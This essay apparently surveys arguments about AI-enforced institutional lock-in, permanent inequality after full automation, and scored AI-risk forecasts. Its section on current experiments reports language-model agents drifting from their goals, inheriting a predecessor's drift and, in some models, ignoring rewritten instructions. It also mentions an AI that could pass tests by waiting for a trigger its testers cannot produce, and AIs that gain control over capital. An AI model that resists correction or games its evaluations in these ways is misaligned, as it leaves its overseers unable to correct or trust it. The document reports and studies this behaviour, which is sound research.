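Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's main answer is to reset AI systems often to a state that the institution has thoroughly tested. In jobs that need long experience, less experienced systems would supervise the more experienced ones and approve their important decisions. For the most serious questions, the institution would start many copies of the original mind and give them the evidence in different orders. If the order changed their conclusions, the institution would know that something irrelevant was affecting their judgment. It could also block any argument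 that kept corrupting its systems.

In the extreme case, the institution could stop philosophical or technological progress. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth because it is compatible with complete stagnation. This answers Hanson's point about decay only if the institution can stop change across the whole world, so that software need not adapt. They also acknowledge that constantly resetting human minds would be a severe ethical problem, and that resetting AI minds might be one too.

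### What experiments on current AI add

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems keep to the goals they are given. These experiments last for dozens or hundreds of steps, so they can't show whether a yearly risk is anywhere near 7 in 10 million, but they test some of the proposed safeguards.

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), every agent tested tended to drift further from its goal when a long task required it to adapt and something pushed it away from that goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated one of these tests with newer models. The agents managed a simulated investment fund and had to maximise profit, while messages urged them to care about emissions instead. All the newer models kept pursuing profit for 30 steps, apart from small fluctuations.

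Then Menon and colleagues had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Several newer models that had resisted the pressure when they worked alone now continued in the older model's direction. Across the versions of the experiment, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

A reset brings back a fresh copy of the original mind with its original goals, but someone has to tell the copy what has happened since, and that record may come from the systems the copy is supposed to check. Giving several copies different summaries helps only if the summaries do not all repeat the same mistake.

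Menon and colleagues also tried changing an agent's goal halfway through by rewriting its instructions. Two models, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept pursuing the old goal. Such persistence might suit an institution meant to be permanent, but its founders would have trouble correcting a goal they had specified badly.

Studies of whether AI that can revise itself keeps its values have had mixed results. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 experiments with six models. For every model, honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared among the values in most runs, and they lasted through more than 100 modifications. No model developed values that favoured deception or harm. But a model can keep the word "honesty" while changing the behaviour the word refers to. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents started with different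 statements of values. When the agents could rewrite these statements, they seemed to make them longer and more specific to the task, and the gap between the best and worst average scores shrank by two-thirds. The agents' work appears to have reshaped their values, which is the kind of drift that an institution would want to prevent.

Drift can also be hard to see in any single system. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes simulated conversations between AI personas with assigned values. Even in the least stable model, only 6.4 per cent of personas changed their overall position by the stricter test, yet the values of the whole population shifted systematically. A supervisor who examined each system separately could approve nearly all of them and miss the overall shift.

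Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would use majority votes to remove random drift in judgment, as well as random errors in files. Votes work less well if the voters make the same mistakes. Suppose each of *N* voters is right with probability *p*, and the average correlation between any two of them is *ρ*. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share who are right as

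*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

If *ρ* is zero, the variance approaches zero as voters are added, but if *ρ* is 0.1, it never falls below the level that ten independent voters would give, even with a million voters.

Current models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had made them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent.

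These tests measured knowledge, not loyalty, and an institution might deliberately train its systems to differ. But copies of one mind would presumably share even more mistakes than models from different companies. To guard against systematic drift, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervision, simulated emergencies, and tools that read an AI's internal workings, rather than votes. They admit that an AI could get past tests by waiting for a signal that its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for highly transparent AGI could eventually build it.

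### Why earlier regimes fell

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman then turn to history. They list four overlapping reasons why governments have not lasted, and explain how each might disappear.

| Cause of instability | Example | How it might disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | The Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
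| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the ideology of the Soviet Union and China | AGI does not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
| New technologies and values | Farming favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism to spread | Inventors eventually run out of major discoveries, and a dominant power is too far ahead for rivals to benefit before then |
| Rebellion | Soldiers or police join a coup or refuse to stop it | Loyal AI replaces the soldiers and police |

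It is uncertain how much leaders' deaths contribute to political change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But they also cite a then-unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, dictators who did not age would still need protection from whatever removes most dictators now.

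Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AI could supply that protection. They calculate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips that could probably match the computing power of a human brain, and they expect the price to fall. A rich enough institution could assign an AI guard to every person. They doubt it would need to go that far, because it might only have to stop people from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power, or escaping into space to found one.

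An institution that already dominates the world could secure all these protections much more easily. Hanson objects that MacAskill's book assumes such a takeover without explaining it. He argues that immortal beings could go on competing indefinitely, as bacteria do. He thinks the only scenario in the book that could produce a lasting takeover is a single AI suddenly outgrowing everyone else, and he has long been sceptical of that.

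The philosopher Eric Schliesser, who also reviewed MacAskill's book, raises a related objection in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022). He points out that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's strongest claim begins with most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up the institution. He considers this a utopian hope for near world peace, especially under the stress of climate change.

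This objection makes a lasting institution of that kind less likely, though it does not refute the claim that one is feasible. A country could also dominate without world peace, through conquest or a lead in AI. That route needs its own forecast, and the American monopoly on atomic bombs showed that a lead in a powerful technology does not always bring control.

Karnofsky had identified the same difficulty in his own case for lasting stability. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his earlier discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. He thought technology could greatly reduce ageing, disorder and natural disasters as causes of change, but that competition between societies was less likely to go away. It might still end if the first developer of advanced AI gained the equivalent of a lead of several centuries, if the great powers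 agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if space settlements turned out to be easier to defend than to attack.

Riedel, whose informal notes Karnofsky had relied on, later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. The paper supplies much of the detail about error correction and drift that Karnofsky's account lacked, but it mostly assumes dominance, so competition is still the argument's weakest point.

Karnofsky adds that the future could be predictable even if competition continues. The most ambitious, hardest-working and most aggressive beings might fill the galaxy, much as in Hanson's forecast of an economy of ems. People might also set up rules to preserve diversity and change. He thinks events this century could determine which of these futures occurs, and that most of his broader argument for the century's importance would hold even if lock-in were impossible.

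Another objection is that a ruler without rivals would fall apart from within. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues that minds and governments are never fully unified. They hold together while acting against outside resistance and soon become incoherent without it. But all the known examples come from humans and other evolved minds, and copies of one carefully checked AGI might be far more united than any human government. Emulated people might not be as united as those copies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that copies of one person could come into conflict because each would care about its own happiness.

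Even an institution that dominated Earth might eventually meet aliens as powerful as itself. Hanson expects this in roughly a billion years, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also think it would probably take billions of years. The possibility of such a meeting is therefore a good objection to the claim that an institution could last forever, but not to the claim that it could last millions of years.

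### From possible to likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say they are not arguing that the future depends heavily on choices made today. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goals they could not later change, or perhaps most people would reach similar conclusions about what is good if they thought for long enough. They also do not argue that extreme stability must take great effort. Values might settle by default once major inventions had stopped, people no longer died of old age, and anyone could easily align AI with any goal.

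MacAskill goes further in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, where he argues that events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have effects that last as long as civilisation does. MacAskill accepts the argument about AGI-run institutions and adds other mechanisms:

- **Immortal rulers.** If Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the government, the police and the army with copies of himself.
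- **Designed citizens.** A dictator who chose the preferences of new beings would not need to watch them, because they would never want to rebel.
- **Self-modification.** A religious zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt.
- **Strong defences.** If nobody can conquer a defended star system, whoever settles it first can keep it for as long as they like.

Strong defences are an answer to Karnofsky's worry about competition, because they could let rivals coexist forever without any ruling the others. MacAskill also thinks countries could bind themselves with treaties that AGI enforces.

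MacAskill argues that a government need not be permanently secure from the start. If it can hold power for ten years, it can use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It takes 17 such stages to pass a million years. With a 95 per cent chance of success at each stage, the government would have only a 42 per cent chance of getting that far. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need 99.4 per cent at each stage. For permanence to be likely, the chance of failure must therefore keep shrinking from one stage to the next, even though each stage is twice as long as the one before.

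In his 2022 book, MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which people can shape for a while before it sets. He likens the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, when many philosophies competed before Chinese culture became more rigid. Schliesser objects that MacAskill gives no measure of how malleable a society is, and at times even describes modern culture as homogeneous. He also points out that the Hundred Schools flourished during the Warring States period. China may have had many philosophies then because it had no empire, in which case political institutions matter more than MacAskill allows. Technology does not always narrow the range of ideas either, since the invention of writing greatly widened it.

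These are good criticisms of the historical analogy. The 2025 essay depends on it less, because MacAskill now argues mainly that specific causes of change will disappear. But his comparisons of history to a roulette wheel and to a ball that rolls over hills until it settles in a valley still need some equivalent of friction. A commenter on his Effective Altruism Forum summary of the essay (2025) suggests that slowing growth could play this role, since changes in technology, the economy and population cause much social change, and all three will slow after a burst of growth driven by AI. This is plausible, but slower growth would not stop the other causes of change, such as political conflict and new moral ideas.

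### A third of the variance

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking over. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. For a forecaster whose beliefs are consistent,

variance today = expected variance left in 2100 + variance of the average that the forecaster will expect in 2100

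If the expected variance left in 2100 is two-thirds of today's, the last term must account for the other third. MacAskill's estimate therefore implies that well-informed people will change their expectations a great deal by then.

Suppose the future can only be good or bad, with even odds today. The variance would fall by a third if events this century moved everyone's probability of a good future to either 79 or 21 per cent. It would also fall by a third, on average, if there were a one-in-three chance that this century settled the matter and a two-in-three chance that nobody learned anything. These are very different forecasts, and it is unclear from the estimate which one MacAskill has in mind.

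Researchers could test the idea on something narrower than the value of the whole future, which no one can observe. They could ask a panel for the probability that a single government will control most of the world's military power in the year 2300, and put the same question to a new panel every ten years. If AGI arrived and the answers had hardly changed by 2100, that would count against MacAskill's estimate, at least for this feature of the world. Large changes would support the estimate, but less strongly, because forecasters can become more certain without becoming more accurate. Between 1941 and 1947, for example, Burnham changed his forecast of who would rule the world, and both forecasts were wrong.

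Some of the assumptions could be tested sooner. In August 2025, MacAskill estimated a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid and self-reinforcing progress in AI, would start within ten years. That forecast could be scored in 2035 if someone set the criteria now. An explosion by then would make his mechanisms more urgent, but it would not show whether any of them could last.

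## Permanent inequality after full automation, and the case that liberal institutions would prevent it

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, forecasts permanent inequality once machines can replace all human labour. This inequality could arise under ordinary property law, whereas a ruler who wanted to keep the world's institutions in place for ever would have to build something to enforce them.

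The core of the argument comes from Thomas Piketty, a French economist who claimed in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

### Why inequality from capital used to correct itself

When the rich build up capital (machines, buildings and everything else productive apart from labour) faster than the workforce grows, each extra machine adds less than the one before, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. Returns on capital therefore fall, while wages rise because workers with more equipment produce more. In the past, this kept the accumulation of capital from making incomes ever more unequal.

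A standard formula gives the share of income that goes to capital:

*aK*^*r* / (*aK*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*r*)

*K* is the amount of capital and *L* is the amount of labour. Both are set to 1 at the start, so *a* is capital's starting share of income. *r* describes how easily machines can replace people. The next table shows what happens if capital starts with 30 per cent of income and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold.

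| *r* | Machines and people | Capital's share | Total output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Each needs the other | 0.4% | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 | In between | 30% | 4.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 0.5 | Machines replace people fairly easily | 81% | 13.7 times | 3.7 times |
| 1 | Perfect substitutes | 98% | 30.7 times | Unchanged |

In the top row, capital owners have a hundred times as many machines but earn 98 per cent less from them. Most evidence suggests that *r* has been below zero so far. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They expect advanced AI and robots to change that.

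The table also shows that labour can lose most of its share of income while wages rise. When *r* is 0.5, workers' share falls from 70 to 19 per cent, but they earn nearly four times as much. Trammell and Patel accept that wages might be very high after full automation, but their forecast is about how far everyone else would fall behind the owners of capital.

### How the gap would grow

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75.

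But people do not own the same mix of assets. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in their homes, which contribute nothing to making robots or running AI. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, and Trammell and Patel estimate a Gini coefficient well over 0.9 for share ownership. They suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95 even if everyone then saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

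If people's saving and returns differ, inequality never settles. Of two equal fortunes, one growing at 5 per cent a year and the other at 4 per cent, the first will be 2.6 times as large as the second after a century and about 120 times as large after five centuries. That is a long time for any fortune to last, but Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5 per cent after full automation. If the two fortunes grew at 50 and 40 per cent a year, the first would be 120 times as large after about 69 years.

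Large investors already have an advantage because they can buy into private companies. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. New entrepreneurs' fortunes still overtake old ones, but Trammell and Patel expect this to stop when the entrepreneurs are machines that investors own and pass on to their children. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to import equipment and put their cheap labour to better use.

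The forecast depends on five conditions:

- Machines can replace human labour in almost everything people buy.
- Courts and governments keep protecting property, and people remain its owners.
- Some people go on saving more than others or earning higher returns.
- No war, revolution or extravagant heir breaks up the great fortunes.
- Governments do not tax capital heavily and redistribute it.

If each of the five conditions had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance of all five holding would be 33 per cent. Trammell and Patel give no such probabilities. They also decline to predict how long growth would last after AGI and leave open whether an equal distribution of capital would be better.

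### Whether labour's share would disappear

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income a good deal, but argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that a share close to 100 per cent requires much stronger assumptions. People add to their capital only while its return covers depreciation and rewards them for waiting. If the return falls below that level, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 per cent.

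In the formula, when *r* is 0.5, the return on capital falls as capital builds up, but never below 30 per cent of its starting level. Suppose, as an invented example, that capital at first earns 10 per cent a year before depreciation, so the return can never fall below 3 per cent. If machines lose 5 per cent of their value each year and savers want another 3 per cent, people will stop adding capital once the return falls to 8 per cent. By then, capital per worker has only about doubled, and capital's share has risen from 30 to 38 per cent.

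If better technology made the whole economy 2.7 times as productive, the return would never fall below 8 per cent and accumulation would never stop. Albrecht replies that fast progress also makes equipment obsolete sooner. He suggests that AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value a year, which would raise the required return to 33 per cent. In this example, productivity would then have to rise 11-fold for accumulation to continue indefinitely.

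That is a large increase, but machines that design and build better machines might well achieve it. Obsolescence also results from rapid progress, so it would shrink when progress slowed, while productivity would stay high. Albrecht's objection is therefore strongest for the decades when AI is improving fast. It also concerns only how income divides between labour and capital, and a few families could own nearly all the capital even if capital's share of income stopped at 70 per cent.

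People might also keep paying for work because a human does it. Ben Thompson argues this in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, noting that farming employed 81 per cent of Americans in 1810 and employs about 1 per cent now. Machines took over the farm work, and people moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. Thompson expects people to keep wanting art, company and entertainment from one another.

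An experiment offers some support for this. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, described it in June 2026 when Patel interviewed him together with Trammell. People would pay much more for a unique art print by a human than for one by an AI. When they learned that there were 500 copies, the price of the human's print dropped sharply and the price of the AI's did not change. Buyers seem to have been paying for a connection with the artist, which is hard to mass-produce.

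Trammell answered with an imaginary Mongolian economist of the distant past, who might have expected people to tire of horses, yogurt and tents as these became plentiful, and to spend all their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. Trammell mainly predicts that the variety of automated goods will grow in the same way, leaving human work with a tiny share of spending, but he told Patel that "it could go either way". This is more cautious than the essay, in which the share going to robot owners rises to 100 per cent.

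### Whether the owners would keep their property

Other critics accept the essay's economics but doubt its assumptions about the world. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from the essay's premises, but only with several unstated ones added. Humans must survive, remain the main owners of capital, and invest sensibly in a world of minds far quicker than their own. Everyone must also keep respecting property claims of unlimited size, up to whole galaxies. Mowshowitz considers this implausible, and quotes Yudkowsky's comparison of such a claim to a crayon note waved at the sea. Thompson also finds it odd that such powerful machines would still obey human owners and the property law of 2025.

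These critics are right that property depends on power. Ownership of a company is usually an entry in a register, which has value because a state will enforce it. The Russian and Chinese revolutions voided many of these entries within a few years. For a family to have a 90 per cent chance of keeping its claims for five centuries, the yearly risk of losing them must be below about 1 in 4,750. If fortunes grew fast enough to produce the same gap in 69 years, the yearly risk could be as high as 1 in 650. Faster economic growth therefore makes the forecast less dependent on property law lasting for centuries, although such rapid growth might itself cause that law to collapse.

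Ending human property rights would not bring equality, however. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argued that AIs will probably come to own the capital, because they will understand new kinds of investment sooner than people do, and that the human share will fall to roughly zero. If the most patient savers accumulate the most wealth, as the essay argues, an AI that saves everything will become richer than any human family. Patel similarly suggested in the June interview that a few agents who care only about accumulating wealth could end up determining what the whole economy produces.

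Stratechery and Mowshowitz also question whether inequality would matter if everyone had plenty. Mowshowitz would let someone else own a galaxy in exchange for a thousand times his present wealth and freedom from ageing. He accepts one serious worry, that great wealth can buy political power and the poor would then keep their comforts only as long as the rich allowed it.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive global tax on capital. They think redistribution should become easier in some ways if democracy survives. Governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

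Taxing capital is difficult because capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment then goes to the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital after about a decade at an interest rate of 5 per cent, and after a year at 100 per cent. Factories that need no workers could go almost anywhere, including international waters and outer space.

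Albrecht adds that even a worldwide tax cannot stop people from saving less. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will save less until the return before tax has risen enough to provide it. Workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages. This is a good reason for caution while people still live on wages, but a weaker one in the world Trammell and Patel describe, where most people would have little in wages to lose.

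*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares giving everyone a stake in capital with taxing capital to pay everyone a basic income. After-tax incomes are the same under both policies as long as the basic income keeps pace with income from capital, but under the second, capital owners would have a reason to lobby for slower increases in the basic income. If their income grew by 10 per cent a year and the basic income by 5 per cent, the basic income would lose three-quarters of its value relative to theirs in 30 years. Even a correct forecast of what machines can produce would not settle how people share it, as with Keynes's fifteen-hour week.

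### What Marx missed

Karl Marx also expected industry to push wages down and concentrate wealth and power in a few hands. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that Marx identified real trends but extended them without asking how institutions would respond, and they think many writers on AI are repeating his mistake. Markets created jobs he could not have imagined, and voters built welfare states. Wages are now far higher than in his day and, by Goldstein and Salib's account, inequality is lower and political power more widely spread.

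They also argue that an early lead need not be permanent. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor US Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to the people who can make the best use of them, and an owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent a substitute. If a company still becomes too powerful, a democracy can break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

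Trade does less to spread wealth than this suggests. Someone who sells an oil field for a fair price is no poorer afterwards. The old industrial fortunes became a smaller share of total wealth largely because outsiders built new ones and because the owners or their heirs spent the money or gave it away. Trammell and Patel expect that machines will take over entrepreneurship, so outsiders will no longer build new fortunes, and that trusts will prevent heirs from spending the old ones.

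The failure of Marx's forecast also has two explanations, and full automation would affect them differently. Goldstein and Salib mainly credit liberal institutions. Trammell and Patel attribute the past rise in wages to the fact that machines still needed workers. British wages began to climb steadily around the mid-nineteenth century, when most British men could not yet vote, so democracy cannot be the whole explanation. To the extent that Marx's forecast failed because machines needed workers, its failure is weak evidence about what would happen under full automation.

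Goldstein and Salib's arguments about democracy are stronger. One draws on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites accept democracy because they fear revolt. Promising to share their wealth would not be enough to prevent one, because elites could break the promise once the danger passed, whereas the vote is hard to take back. Another argument is that democracy makes mistakes easier to correct, since voters can remove a government when they notice things going badly, even if they don't know which policy is best.

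This argument is weaker if the rich never have to fear a revolt, and Garfinkel worried that automation could remove that fear. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology may put terrible weapons within reach of ordinary people and give rulers more to fear. They add that AI agents with goals of their own but little money might also press for redistribution. Trammell and Patel likewise suggest that people no longer needed for production could still have power because they can cause destruction.

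This is an uncomfortable basis for democracy, and probably a weak one. Kulveit pointed out in his comment on Trammell and Patel's essay that engineered diseases threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A government that did fear such attacks would have reason to watch its citizens more closely, or to want fewer of them. If AI agents won redistribution for themselves, it might not reach any humans.

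### The recommendation and the forecast

"Liberalism forever" is mainly a recommendation. Goldstein and Salib favour markets and democracy because they expect these to produce better results on average than any alternative. They would keep this view even if liberalism achieved only a tenth of the value physically possible, as long as nothing else did better.

They illustrate the point with a choice between two strategies. In one, a small group with good morals seizes power and has a 20 per cent chance of bringing about a future worth half as much as the best possible one, which gives an expected value of 10 per cent of the best. In the other, society stays liberal and is certain of a future worth 45 per cent of the best.

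The critics dispute this certainty, but the recommendation does not depend on it. In this example, if a failed liberal order is worth nothing, staying liberal is the better choice whenever its chance of success is above about 22 per cent. Someone could therefore agree with Goldstein and Salib about what to do and still think that liberal institutions will probably fail.

Goldstein and Salib base their recommendation on a forecast to which they attach no probability or date. If AI develops in liberal societies, voters who lose their jobs will demand redistribution and get it, and no single institution will become strong enough to use AGI to make its values permanent. They also expect that liberal institutions will have to change, perhaps radically. If every AI had a vote, for instance, whoever could afford the most computing power could create enough voters to win an election. Goldstein and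 Salib suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely act for a particular person, or capping AIs' total share of votes.

With so much room for reform, almost any surviving government might claim to be liberal. A fair test would have to define the essentials in advance, for example that most adults can vote, elections can remove leaders, and private owners can trade without the state's permission.

### When the state no longer needs its people

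*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) challenges the forecast's basic premise. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work to run. Companies need staff and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator's police can refuse an order. People easily overlook the effect of this dependence because nobody has seen a society without it.

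AI could remove the dependence without a coup or any sudden jump in ability. Companies that insist on human decisions may lose to faster rivals, and countries that do so may fall behind their enemies. People will stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which will make the machines harder to do without. In a mild version, people stay rich but have little say in what happens. In the worst version, machines outbid them for land and energy, and they can no longer afford to live.

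Kulveit and colleagues do not expect one part of society to make up for failures in another. Companies can spend their profits from AI on lobbying and advertising. Redistribution might keep everyone fed, but it would also leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

Goldstein and Salib reply that redistribution would prevent hunger and also keep people as the economy's main customers, so companies would have to make what people want. They also object to a comparison with oil states. Kulveit and colleagues rely on the theory of the "rentier state", which concerns governments that live on income from abroad and need only a few citizens to collect it. Goldstein and Salib argue that a government that taxed AI companies at home would depend on the companies' owners, who could refuse to pay or shut down production.

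The point about customers is good, but it assumes that the payments continue and that people's wishes remain their own. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will also shape what people want. The point about owners is weaker, because a state can seize a data centre more easily than it can make striking workers work. Elsewhere in the same paper, Goldstein and Salib say it would be politically easy for voters to expropriate a single dominant AI company. If so, its owners would have little leverage over the government.

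Rich democracies also pay pensions to tens of millions of people who have stopped working, which is evidence against the idea that states look after only the people they need. Pensioners get this treatment largely because they vote, and politicians often hesitate to offend them. But most pensioners worked for decades first, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to need one. Nobody knows whether voters could defend such payments if hardly anyone had ever had a job. Kulveit and colleagues describe how voters might lose and call the risk substantial, but don't estimate its probability.

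### Observations that could settle the disagreement

The three works disagree most clearly about human labour, the ownership of machines and the power of voters.

| | Trammell and Patel | Goldstein and Salib | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labour after full automation | A negligible share of income | Could be well paid or worthless | A share close to zero |
| Who controls the machines | The richest and most patient savers | Depends on tax policy, and could be most citizens | Increasingly the machines themselves |
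| Whether voters can secure a share | Yes, if democracy survives and countries coordinate | Yes | Less and less |

For some time, wages will be a poor guide to which of the three works is right. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. A long rise in wages would therefore fit all three works. The lack of mass unemployment would fit them too. In the June interview with Patel, Imas said that any effect of AI on American jobs was hard to see.

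Following the supply chain of particular goods would be more informative. Trammell told Patel that capital receives only about half the value of American computers and electronics, once one counts the work that went into the parts and into the machines that made them. If that figure approached 100 per cent in many large industries and labour still kept its share of the whole economy, Trammell and Patel's central prediction would be in doubt. To test their claim about heirs, researchers could check every ten years how much of the wealth of the richest thousand families belongs to families that were already on the list.

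Evidence about who makes decisions would help distinguish permanent human inequality from a loss of human control. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major company decisions AIs make and how much money AIs spend without supervision. If a few rich people owned everything and directed it themselves, that would fit Trammell and Patel's forecast. If the owners kept their shares but could no longer understand or overrule what their companies did, Kulveit and colleagues would be closer to the truth, even though official wealth figures might look the same.

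The best test of Goldstein and Salib's forecast would be a democracy that raised most of its revenue from AI profits and in which most adults had no job. If payments to citizens kept up with economic growth through several changes of government, that would be strong evidence that voters do not need economic power to influence government. If the payments fell steadily behind although most voters wanted them to rise, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' view. No such country exists yet, but researchers could start by checking whether governments become less responsive to the public as taxes on wages make up a smaller share of revenue.

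## AI forecasts scored part-way: the 2022 risk tournament and "AI 2027"

Nobody can yet score a forecast of the order that will follow transformative AI. But some forecasters also predicted what would happen before then, and the dates for many of those predictions have passed. In 2022 the organisers of a forecasting tournament asked participants how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100, and also asked them about the next few years. In April 2025 five writers published "AI 2027", a story that begins with the AI products of that summer and ends with either human extinction or a world government.

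### Specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 forecasters came from two groups of similar size. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes them as having different claims to knowledge about the future: specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and superforecasters, who had a proven record of forecasting over short periods.

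Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the Institute, describes four stages. Forecasters first worked alone, then in teams from their own group, then in teams that mixed the two groups. Finally, they read another team's reasoning and could revise their answers. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

These were the median forecasts for AI by 2100:

| | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
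|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The specialists thought AI was about eight times as likely to cause human extinction by 2100 as the superforecasters did, and four months of argument changed few minds. If AI has not wiped out humanity by then, that will do little to settle the disagreement. The specialists gave that outcome a 97 per cent chance and the superforecasters 99.6 per cent, so it would shift the odds towards the superforecasters' view by a factor of only 1.03.

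### Paying people to predict each other

Most people forecasting in 2022 would not benefit from a prize paid in 2100. Under reciprocal scoring, organisers instead pay forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. If that group is well informed and trying hard, forecasters should be best able to predict its answer by working out the right answer themselves.

Suppose two people guess the median probability that a second panel will give for some disaster by 2100. One guesses 5 per cent and the other 20 per cent, and the panel's median is 4 per cent. Their squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.0256, so the organisers can reward the first person straight away. This discourages people from making wild claims that can't be checked in their lifetimes.

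However, the method also gives a worse score to anyone who is right when the panel is wrong, and the panel could be badly wrong. On one of the tournament's shorter-term questions, superforecasters gave only a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

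A forecaster who guessed the superforecasters' figure of 2.3 per cent exactly would have had a perfect reciprocal score of zero, but as a forecast of the event itself, 2.3 per cent earns a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. A dissenter who said 60 per cent would have had a reciprocal penalty of 0.33 and a Brier score of 0.16. The Institute could find out that the group was wrong about the Olympiad, but it has no such check for extinction by 2100. If both groups have misunderstood AI in the same way, reciprocal scoring will reward forecasters who share the misunderstanding.

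### The questions that have come due

By mid-2025 the Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The next table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
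| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists did better on all four questions, by a factor of between about two and four each time. If the results were independent, together they would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by a factor of about 65, but the real factor is probably much closer to that of a single question. Language models improved faster than people expected, and a group that missed this would have done badly on all four.

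The specialists may also have done well on AI for a reason that hurt them elsewhere. On green technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the specialists were worse:

- Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50. It cost $7.50.
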